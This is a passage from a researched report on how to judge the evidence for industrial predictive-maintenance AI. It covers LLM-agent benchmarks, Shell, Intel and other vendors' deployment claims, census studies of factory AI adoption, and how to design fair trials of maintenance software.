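The test also offers some evidence on knowledge graphs, which Spector.ai says its agents use. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* used 139 of the tasks but put the same records into a graph. GPT-4's success rate rose from 65% to between 82% and 83% when it wrote database queries instead of counting records itself.

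The paper also reports a figure of 99%, which is much less informative. Its two authors got that result by writing rules for the test's own question types, without using a language model. In 53 of the 139 cases, the rules produced an answer without using the graph. The authors acknowledge that another test would need new rules. They also built the graph with their own firm's database, so an independent repeat would be welcome.

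A graph didn't help much with forecasting. GPT-4 succeeded on only 40% of the tasks that needed several specialists, because most of those tasks required running a forecasting or anomaly model, which a database query can't do. Spector.ai's graph may well make its agents better at finding when a pump's bearing was last changed, but it won't alone predict when the bearing will fail.

IBM researchers and academic partners also ran a competition on these tasks in late 2025. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered and 11 finished with a full ranking. Every team had to use the same older model, Llama 3 70B, so the competition measured the engineering around it. Teams could see their scores on 11 tasks. The organisers then tested the teams' best entries on 11 hidden tasks involving other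 types of equipment.

In the part of the competition that tested how agents carried out a plan, public scores didn't predict hidden scores (the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams). The public leader fell from 8 of 11 tasks to 5, while two teams rose from 5 to 7. Thirteen teams are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result suggests that an agent that handles a dozen familiar cases well in a sales demonstration may not do as well on another dozen.

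In both rounds, the three hardest tasks involved work orders. The most successful entries in that part mainly added safeguards that caught bad intermediate outputs and switched to a safer alternative. The organisers also admit that a measure they meant to count for 10% of the score counted for almost nothing, because they recorded it from 0 to 1 and the others from 0 to 100. Correcting the scale would have swapped first and second place.

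### Which sensor shows which fault

*FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models know which sensors reveal which faults. It used 8,296 multiple-choice questions about ten types of equipment, including motors, pumps and compressors. The researchers generated the questions from tables in ISO documents that show which measurements help detect which failures. A typical question asks which sensor would best reveal a given fault in a given machine.

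On the 2,667 questions with one right answer, OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 60.4%. Random guessing would score about 27%. Three human experts averaged 60.2% on a smaller selection, and the best of them scored 66.2%. Such low expert scores suggest that some questions are debatable, or that engineers normally look these things up.

The researchers then had another model reword the questions, and they also changed the order and labels of the options. The meaning was supposed to stay the same, but o1's score fell to 44.2%, and Llama 4 Scout's fell from 54.0% to 24.1%, which is below random guessing. A separate table in the paper implies a smaller fall for o1, so the size of that fall is uncertain.

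A lack of knowledge may not entirely explain the fall. The instructions didn't tell the models how many answers were correct, and after the rewording o1 more often chose a wrong option alongside the right one. *Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows* (2025) reports stable results on the original and reworded questions when the software imposes a fixed structure on the prompt and the answer, which suggests a fairly simple remedy. The test may also understate what an agent can do with access to a plant's own failure tables, although Constantinides and colleagues found that letting an agent search outside sources did not bring the improvement they expected.

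The questions come from tidy tables and contain no sensor readings, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still fail to detect that a loose sensor was causing a vibration signal.

### Newer tests of diagnosis

*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores on 99 tasks written by domain experts. The tasks cover fault classification, remaining life, engine health, safety rules and the costs of maintenance. The agents had 39 tools that run established methods, such as vibration limits and battery-ageing models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.6%. These scores aren't comparable with the 65% on IBM's test, because the tasks are different.

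Much of the agents' success depended on the tools, without which Opus 4.6 completed only 25% of the tasks. Most failures came from making correct calls in the wrong order, such as requesting a prediction before loading the data it depends on. Ordinary code can prevent some of these errors by blocking steps that are called too early. Success also fell from 84.1% on familiar equipment to 42.7% when an agent moved from diagnosing bearings to motors, which is a concern for any company selling to five industries.

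Li and colleagues say their test includes no pumps, hydraulic systems, wind-turbine drivetrains or heating and cooling equipment, because they chose machines with good public data. They also revised or dropped any task that an expert couldn't solve with the available tools, so the test gives little evidence of whether an agent can recognise a problem it has no means of solving. They describe the test as a repeatable stand-in for live use and invite others to add the missing equipment.

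In most of these tests an agent gives one final answer, but a technician can try something and look again. McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026) built a simulated espresso machine with nine possible faults for *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* The agent sees eight sensor readings, guesses the fault, and chooses an action, such as descaling, and a sensor to read next. It has up to ten turns. Of the 12 models tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate on the first guess, at 61.1%, compared with about 11% for chance.

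Most of the commercial models identified the fault after another turn or two, though in a refinery each wrong guess could mean opening a healthy machine. Claude 4.5 Sonnet needed 1.74 turns on average, compared with 5 for a program that guesses at random without repeating. The newer Claude 5 Sonnet needed 2.26, so a newer general-purpose model isn't necessarily better at this work. The models took an average of 1.53 turns to identify a failed heating element, but 4.23 to identify scale in the pipes, which shows up only indirectly, through reduced flow.

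McCabe and colleagues found that a model needed an average of 4.85 turns when its answers to the same opening readings varied, about the same as guessing by elimination, and 2.46 when they were consistent. A plant could use inconsistency as a warning sign by asking an agent the same question several times and calling an engineer if the answers disagreed. However, the simulation is much simpler than a plant, and its sensors supply informative summaries instead of long, noisy records.

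A product like Spector.ai's might put a language model on top of the specialised diagnostic model that many plants already have. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested that arrangement with seven recent language models on 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant. The language models identified the condition correctly 64.7% of the time from the process data alone. They reached 77.4% when they were also given the specialised model's diagnosis, which was still below the 83.3% that the specialised model scored on its own.

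A language model that always chose the right diagnosis when either source had it would have reached 92.8%. The main problem was that the language models often didn't use the specialised model's correct diagnoses. In 295 cases the specialised model was right and the language model was initially wrong, and the language model was still wrong afterwards in 140 of them. It adopted a wrong diagnosis from the specialised model in only 15 of 99 cases. Explicitly instructing the language models to weigh the two sources didn't remove the gap.

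The estimated 5.9-point loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.0. Kim also told the language models that the specialised diagnosis was not itself physical evidence, which may have led them to give it less weight. He deliberately chose a specialised model that made enough errors to leave room for improvement. Even so, the result gives buyers a reason to compare the whole product with the best diagnostic model inside it, because the language model may explain a fault well and still make the diagnosis worse.

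Kim's data came from simulated plants, laboratory rigs and one commercial metal-etching machine. In *Agentic4PDM*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2026) got closer to ordinary plant data by including an unfiltered test set from a customer. Their agents compare each signal with labelled examples of every possible fault, then suggest further measurements if the evidence is unclear. The system had a higher average F1 across fault types than the other methods they tried. However, they were testing their own system on their own customer's data, and they scored its diagnoses, not repairs. Spector.ai could run a comparable test using only a customer's past records, if the plant had recorded what its crews found.

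## Reports from plants that use such systems

None of the press coverage or investor profiles of Spector.ai names a plant that uses its software. Entrepreneur India mentions "global enterprise customers" but doesn't identify them. Inc42 quotes the chief executive as saying the new money will help "deliver measurable improvements", but no customer has published a measurement. The closest evidence comes from plants that use rival products or have built their own systems.

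### Shell's 13,000 machines

The oil company Shell has one of the largest maintenance programmes of this kind. According to C3 AI (2026), the US firm that supplies the software, the two companies have worked together since 2018 and now monitor more than 13,000 pieces of equipment. *Shell Scales Predictive Maintenance to 10,000 Pieces*, published in the trade journal JPT when the programme was smaller, lists control valves, pumps and compressors among the equipment monitored.

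Shell was monitoring more than 10,000 pieces of equipment by March 2022, when C3 AI interviewed Shell vice president Dan Jeavons for *How Shell Scaled AI Predictive Maintenance to Monitor 10,000 Pieces of Equipment* (2022). So Shell added roughly 2,500 machines a year at first and about 700 a year since. It may have started with the machines where a warning was most valuable. According to a 2023 Business Wire release, the equipment was located at "tens of Shell assets", where "asset" evidently means a whole site, not a single machine.

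In June 2026 C3 AI announced that Shell was extending the arrangement for several more years. Shell knows its own costs better than outsiders do, so its decision to renew after eight years probably means it has found the software worth the price. But replacing a system connected to 13,000 machines would be expensive, so Shell might renew even if the savings were modest.

The fall in downtime is much harder to determine. C3 AI's president credits the programme with reducing unplanned downtime and "delivering hundreds of millions of dollars in economic value", but gives no period, method or number of hours. The announcement also quotes a vice president of Microsoft, whose cloud service hosts the software, but nobody from Shell. The Shell statement in JPT calls 10,000 monitored machines "an important milestone", which describes the programme's size rather than its results.

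Even if the programme were worth $900 million every year and covered only 20 sites, each site would gain $45 million a year, well below the figure of about $122.6 million per plant implied by Spector.ai's claims. If the $900 million were the total since 2018, each site would have gained less than $6 million a year.

Shell's record is also mostly in anomaly detection. Spector.ai is selling root-cause analysis and remediation. C3 AI says that Shell "will introduce" agents for those tasks under the new agreement, so there are no results from them yet.

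### Intel's water and chillers

Intel has published more detail about its chip factories. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Bradley, Athawale and Sampathkumaran, 2026) describes software that monitors the factories' ultrapure water, chillers and exhaust systems. Bradley, Athawale and Sampathkumaran work for Intel's industrial automation team, so this is a user's account, but they are reporting on their own team's project.

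The water Intel uses to make chips must contain less than 0.7 parts per billion of organic carbon, or the factory may have to stop printing circuits onto its wafers. Intel's models forecast when the resin that purifies the water will run out 90 days ahead, up from 30 days before. Bradley and colleagues report that false positives fell by 82%, and they estimate that preventing contamination saves about $7.5 million a year.

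A 90-day forecast is useful because resin takes time to arrive. In the example, delivery takes 14 days, so the software sends an alert 21 days before the predicted failure. Resin also wears out gradually and is measured constantly, so its failure is easier to predict than that of a bearing that seizes within days.

According to the summary, the system detects anomalies in the water 30% faster and cuts technicians' workload by 15% to 20%, but the section on results doesn't explain how the team calculated either figure. The summary also gives savings of "more than 120,000 labor hours" a year, while the later section gives "up to 120,000 hours", which makes the figure a maximum instead of a minimum. At 2,000 hours per worker, 120,000 hours is the working time of 60 people.

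Intel reports that its wider anomaly detection has a true-positive rate above 97% and a false-positive rate below 5%, and gives warnings two to five days earlier. If only 10 of every 1,000 cases were real faults, a false-positive rate just under 5% would still produce about 49 false alarms for every 10 correct ones. Bradley and colleagues don't give the number of machines, the number of faults or the period, so readers can't calculate what share of the alarms were correct.

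Most of the gains that Intel credits to "agentic AI" in its January 2026 white paper seem to come from forecasting models and from joining up data systems, not from agents that choose their own steps. Intel ran its machine-learning pilots on water and chillers in 2024 and 2025, and it dates the agent phase from "2026 onward". A person must still approve each work order that Intel's agents draft.

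### Other vendors' customers

Infinite Uptime, which sells PlantOS, has published one of the more specific results. On its page about a customer called SPCC, the company reports that the plant acted on six recommendations and recovered 56 hours of unplanned downtime in under six months. It attributes the figures to SPCC's own reliability and operations team, which makes them better evidence than a vendor's estimate. The recovered time averages a little over nine hours per recommendation.

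The same page claims "100% prediction accuracy and zero missed faults". Even if all six recommendations were correct, six is a small sample. Software that is right only 61% of the time would get all six right about one time in 20.

Infinite Uptime's *PlantOS™ product catalog* reports 140,641 hours of unplanned downtime "eliminated" at 881 plants by March 2026, or about 160 hours per plant, over an unstated period. According to a footnote, the total is based on predictions that users had confirmed. Users can confirm a fault by opening the machine, but they have to estimate how much downtime it would have caused.

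UptimeAI says its customers gain 2% to 5% of EBITDA, a measure of operating profit before depreciation. For Spector.ai's implied $122.6 million to be 5% of EBITDA, a single plant would need annual EBITDA of about $2.5 billion. UptimeAI doesn't name the customers or explain how it calculated the gain. EBITDA often moves by more than 5% with fuel prices and demand, so a customer couldn't measure the gain from its accounts alone.

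UptimeAI also reports that more than 95% of its pilots lead to full use. Customers who tried the product usually bought it, which is some evidence of its value, but they may have decided before a serious fault could test the software. Cody Berra, an UptimeAI employee, describes the agents' work in more detail in Smart Industry's *Expanding expert decision capacity with AI reasoning agents*. In his example, a pump starts vibrating after maintenance. The agent connects this with a crew's recent work on the coupling, diagnoses misalignment and recommends a laser alignment. Berra says that faster diagnosis brought most of the benefit, but he doesn't name the plant or say how much time it saved.

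Some published gains are unrelated to downtime. NVIDIA's *Industrial and Manufacturing Sector* presents the predictive-maintenance company Tractian as an example of "measurable AI ROI". Tractian cut its model training time by 35% and the cost of running its models by 15%. Those savings go to Tractian, and its customers benefit only if it passes them on or improves its warnings.

### Forecasting in 30,000 US factories

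Economists have studied far more plants than any vendor has described, though in less detail. Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021), in *The Power of Prediction*, worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions to a 2015 survey of more than 30,000 factories. The law required factories to respond, and 70.9% did. This requirement avoids much of the bias in vendors' surveys, which interested firms tend to answer.

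Survey respondents reported how often their plant relied on statistical models for forecasts "in areas such as demand, production, or human resources". The question didn't mention maintenance, so a plant that forecast orders but didn't monitor its equipment would count as a user, and the results are only indirectly relevant to Spector.ai. By this definition, 73% of plants used predictive analytics in 2010 and 80% did in 2015.

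Brynjolfsson and colleagues then compared users with non-users in the same narrow industry that had similar amounts of labour, materials, energy and equipment. Users had 2.9% higher sales. The difference fell to 1.45% after the researchers also allowed for computer equipment, education, management practices and the type of production. For an average plant with sales of $32 million, that is about $464,000 a year.

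Better-run plants might be more likely to use forecasts, so the researchers used government rules on data collection, such as requirements to monitor emissions, as a reason for forecasting that was unrelated to how well a plant was run. About a quarter of the plants were subject to such rules, and these plants used forecasts more often. On this evidence, each step up in forecasting frequency, for example from yearly to monthly, raised sales by 5.1%, compared with 0.9% in the ordinary comparison.

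That method works only if the rules affect productivity through forecasting alone, which one of the paper's examples gives reason to doubt. When the aluminium company Alcoa made safety its priority, it collected much more data on accidents and the condition of its equipment, and productivity rose. Managers could have used these records to fix problems without any statistical forecast. The researchers allow for other uses of data, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

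The timing of the gains is more persuasive evidence that forecasting raised productivity. Plants that adopted forecasting between 2010 and 2015 performed about the same as non-adopters until 2013, were ahead of them by 2014, and had caught up with the earliest adopters by 2016. If high productivity had led plants to adopt forecasting, they should have been ahead before they adopted it. But the plants may have hired better managers who introduced forecasting along with many other changes.

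Plants also vary widely around this average. The table shows the estimated gain in sales from using predictive analytics, with and without three workplace features.

| Feature | Gain with the feature | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer equipment in the top tenth by value | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Share of staff with degrees in the top quarter | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Production designed for steady flow | 3.1% | 0.1% |

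None of the gains in the last column is statistically significant. The result for steady flow is encouraging for Spector.ai, because refineries and chemical works run continuously, have many sensors and lose a lot when equipment stops. The result for computer equipment is less certain, since the gap between 4.1% and 0.8% is significant only at the 10% level. These results suggest that a plant with few sensors and nobody to interpret the output may gain little from buying prediction software.

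### AI can make a factory worse at first

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a newer study by some of the same economists, is less encouraging. It used census data for 2017 and 2021 to study AI in factories, again without singling out maintenance, and found a "J-curve", in which performance falls after a factory starts using AI and improves later. An increase of one standard deviation in the study's index of AI use was associated with a drop of 1.33 percentage points in productivity.

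The estimated drop grew to around 60 percentage points in the analysis meant to isolate cause and effect. A loss that large would ruin most factories, and it shouldn't be read as the typical effect of AI. The estimate applies to plants whose use of AI depended on whether they had the skills for it, and plants that report a skills shortage may have other troubles too.

The pattern is still believable because there were signs of disruption inside the plants. Unfinished goods piled up, and factories bought more robots and cut jobs. Older businesses suffered most. Many stopped keeping up basic routines, such as tracking performance against targets, which accounted for about a third of their losses. Factories that had adopted AI by 2017 then grew faster up to 2021 in sales, employment and output per worker, but that comparison includes only factories that survived.

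Many of the plants that Spector.ai hopes to serve are decades old, so its customers may need to protect existing routines while they install the software. A refinery might keep its engineers' weekly review of vibration trends until the agents have proved reliable. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) studies this problem through cases in predictive maintenance, including how service technicians and data analysts learned to work together.

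*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up covering about 28,500 plants, found that only 22.8% used any AI in 2021. The most commonly reported reasons for not using it were cost and the lack of a suitable use. A plant's earlier productivity didn't predict whether it used AI, which weakens the suspicion that AI users were already more productive. But larger plants and those with more structured management were more likely to use it, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would still be misleading. The data also predate today's AI agents.

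### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Vendors usually compare a plant's downtime before installation with its downtime afterwards. This can overstate the software's benefit, because managers can get a budget for monitoring much more easily after a year of many breakdowns than after a quiet one. If a plant normally loses 300 hours a year to breakdowns, buys the software after losing 500, and returns to normal the next year, its downtime falls by 40% even if the software has no effect.

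Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A simple version of it is

expected hours next year = μ + r(x − μ)

where μ is the plant's long-run average, x is this year's figure and r is the correlation between one year's downtime and the next. If bad years are pure bad luck, r is 0 and the plant should expect 300 hours. If half of the excess carries over, perhaps because the plant still has the same old compressor, r is 0.5. The plant should then expect 400 hours, a fall of 20% without any help.

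The same thing happens when a vendor and a plant choose the most troublesome machines for a trial. In a chart covering three months, *IoT and Predictive Maintenance in Industrial Engineering* (2025) reports that downtime per machine fell 64%, from 14 hours a month to 5. The software may have caused this, but a machine that breaks down twice a year on average has a 61% chance of getting through any three months without a breakdown, so three months with few breakdowns is weak evidence that the software works.

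Plants also change other things when they install software. Technicians notice loose bolts while fitting sensors, engineers correct old records, and a crew may overhaul a compressor while it is stopped for the installation. Bradley and colleagues write that their value came "not from new algorithms alone" but from connecting Intel's systems, and that standardising signal names did most to speed up adoption. A plant could do some of that work without buying any AI. Isolating the effect of one system is harder when a factory runs several kinds of AI at once, as Rockwell Automation's does in Singapore, according to IndustryWeek's *Rockwell’s Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026).

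Vendors also choose which results to publish. Suppose a vendor's software does nothing, and downtime at its 20 customers changes randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 25%. The luckiest customer would typically see a fall of about 47%, and the vendor could write a case study about that plant using only accurate figures. Infinite Uptime has 881 plants to choose from, so SPCC's 56 hours may be weak evidence of results at the others.

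Academic work partly has this problem too, because researchers need a company's permission to use its data. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) relies on sensor and maintenance records that the industrial partner, for commercial reasons, won't allow anyone to release. This is normal, but it means other researchers can't check the results against the records.

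### A fairer trial

Vendors have to install software in stages anyway, so a plant can turn the installation into a proper test at little extra cost. A refinery with 40 similar pumps could connect ten each quarter in a random order. Throughout the year, it could compare the monitored pumps with those still waiting. Because the order is random, both groups should contain about the same share of pumps that have just had a bad year, and should improve by about the same amount through luck.

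effect = change in the monitored group − change in the waiting group

The same calculation works for whole plants. Suppose plants in both groups lost an average of 400 hours in the year before. The monitored plants then lose 280 hours and the waiting plants lose 340. The monitored plants have cut their lost hours by 120, or 30%. But the waiting plants improved by 60 hours without the software, so the software's effect is the remaining 60 hours, or 15%.

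Everyone should agree beforehand which stops count as downtime, and planned repairs should count too. The waiting pumps may still benefit from the software. If engineers learn from it that a certain coupling keeps slipping, they will probably check that coupling on the waiting pumps too, and the trial will understate the software's effect.

The number of machines needed depends on how large the claimed effect is. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, with two groups of equal size, the unmonitored group needs roughly this many failures:

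failures needed = 7.84 × (1 + k) / (1 − k)²

Here k is the share of failures that remain after installation. The last column of the table assumes that each machine fails once every two years on average and that failures are independent.

| Cut in failures | Failures needed in the unmonitored group | Machines per group for a one-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 148 | 296 |
| 50% | 47 | 94 |
| 95% | 9 | 18 |

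A modest benefit is hard to demonstrate at a single plant, which helps to explain why so few convincing results exist. Shell, with 13,000 machines, could do it easily. A 95% cut in failures would be detectable within a year with fewer than 40 machines in total. Spector.ai's headline claim is about hours of downtime, not the number of failures, but an effect anywhere near that size should be easy to demonstrate.

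### When the failure never happens

Vendors have some fair complaints about demands for proof. Serious breakdowns are rare, and a customer with three large compressors can't run a trial on hundreds. A plant that believes the software works won't want to leave half its equipment without it for long, especially if a failure could injure someone. Customers also often forbid vendors to name them. When a warning prevents a breakdown, the plant's accounts show the repair bill but not the cost of the breakdown it avoided.

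A log of predictions partly addresses this problem. Before anyone opens the machine, the software records which part it predicts will fail, how, by when and with what probability, and nobody can edit the entry afterwards. The crew then inspects the part and records its condition, ideally without having seen the prediction's details. The plant also logs every fault the software missed, whether the crew found it during a routine overhaul or after a breakdown.

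If the software makes 40 predictions over two years and the crew confirms 30, its precision is 75%. If the plant also finds 20 faults that the software didn't predict, its recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%. A young company could collect this kind of evidence from its first few customers without waiting for a catastrophic failure. Infinite Uptime's "user-validated" predictions are a version of it, although the public pages don't include the underlying log.

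The log can't show how many hours the plant saved, because the inspection records would be the same however many of the faulty parts would have gone on to fail. Suppose each of the 40 planned repairs stopped production for three hours, 120 hours in all, and a breakdown would have stopped it for ten. If all 30 faulty parts would otherwise have failed in service, the plant avoided 300 hours of breakdowns and saved a net 180 hours. If only ten would have failed before the next scheduled overhaul, it avoided 100 hours and lost a net 20.

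A plant can narrow that range by testing the software's warnings on pumps that have standbys. Where a failure would endanger nobody, it can leave some of the flagged pumps running and record how long they last. It would lose a few bearings, and perhaps some seals and shafts, but it would learn how often a breakdown follows a warning and how much time the warning gives the crew.
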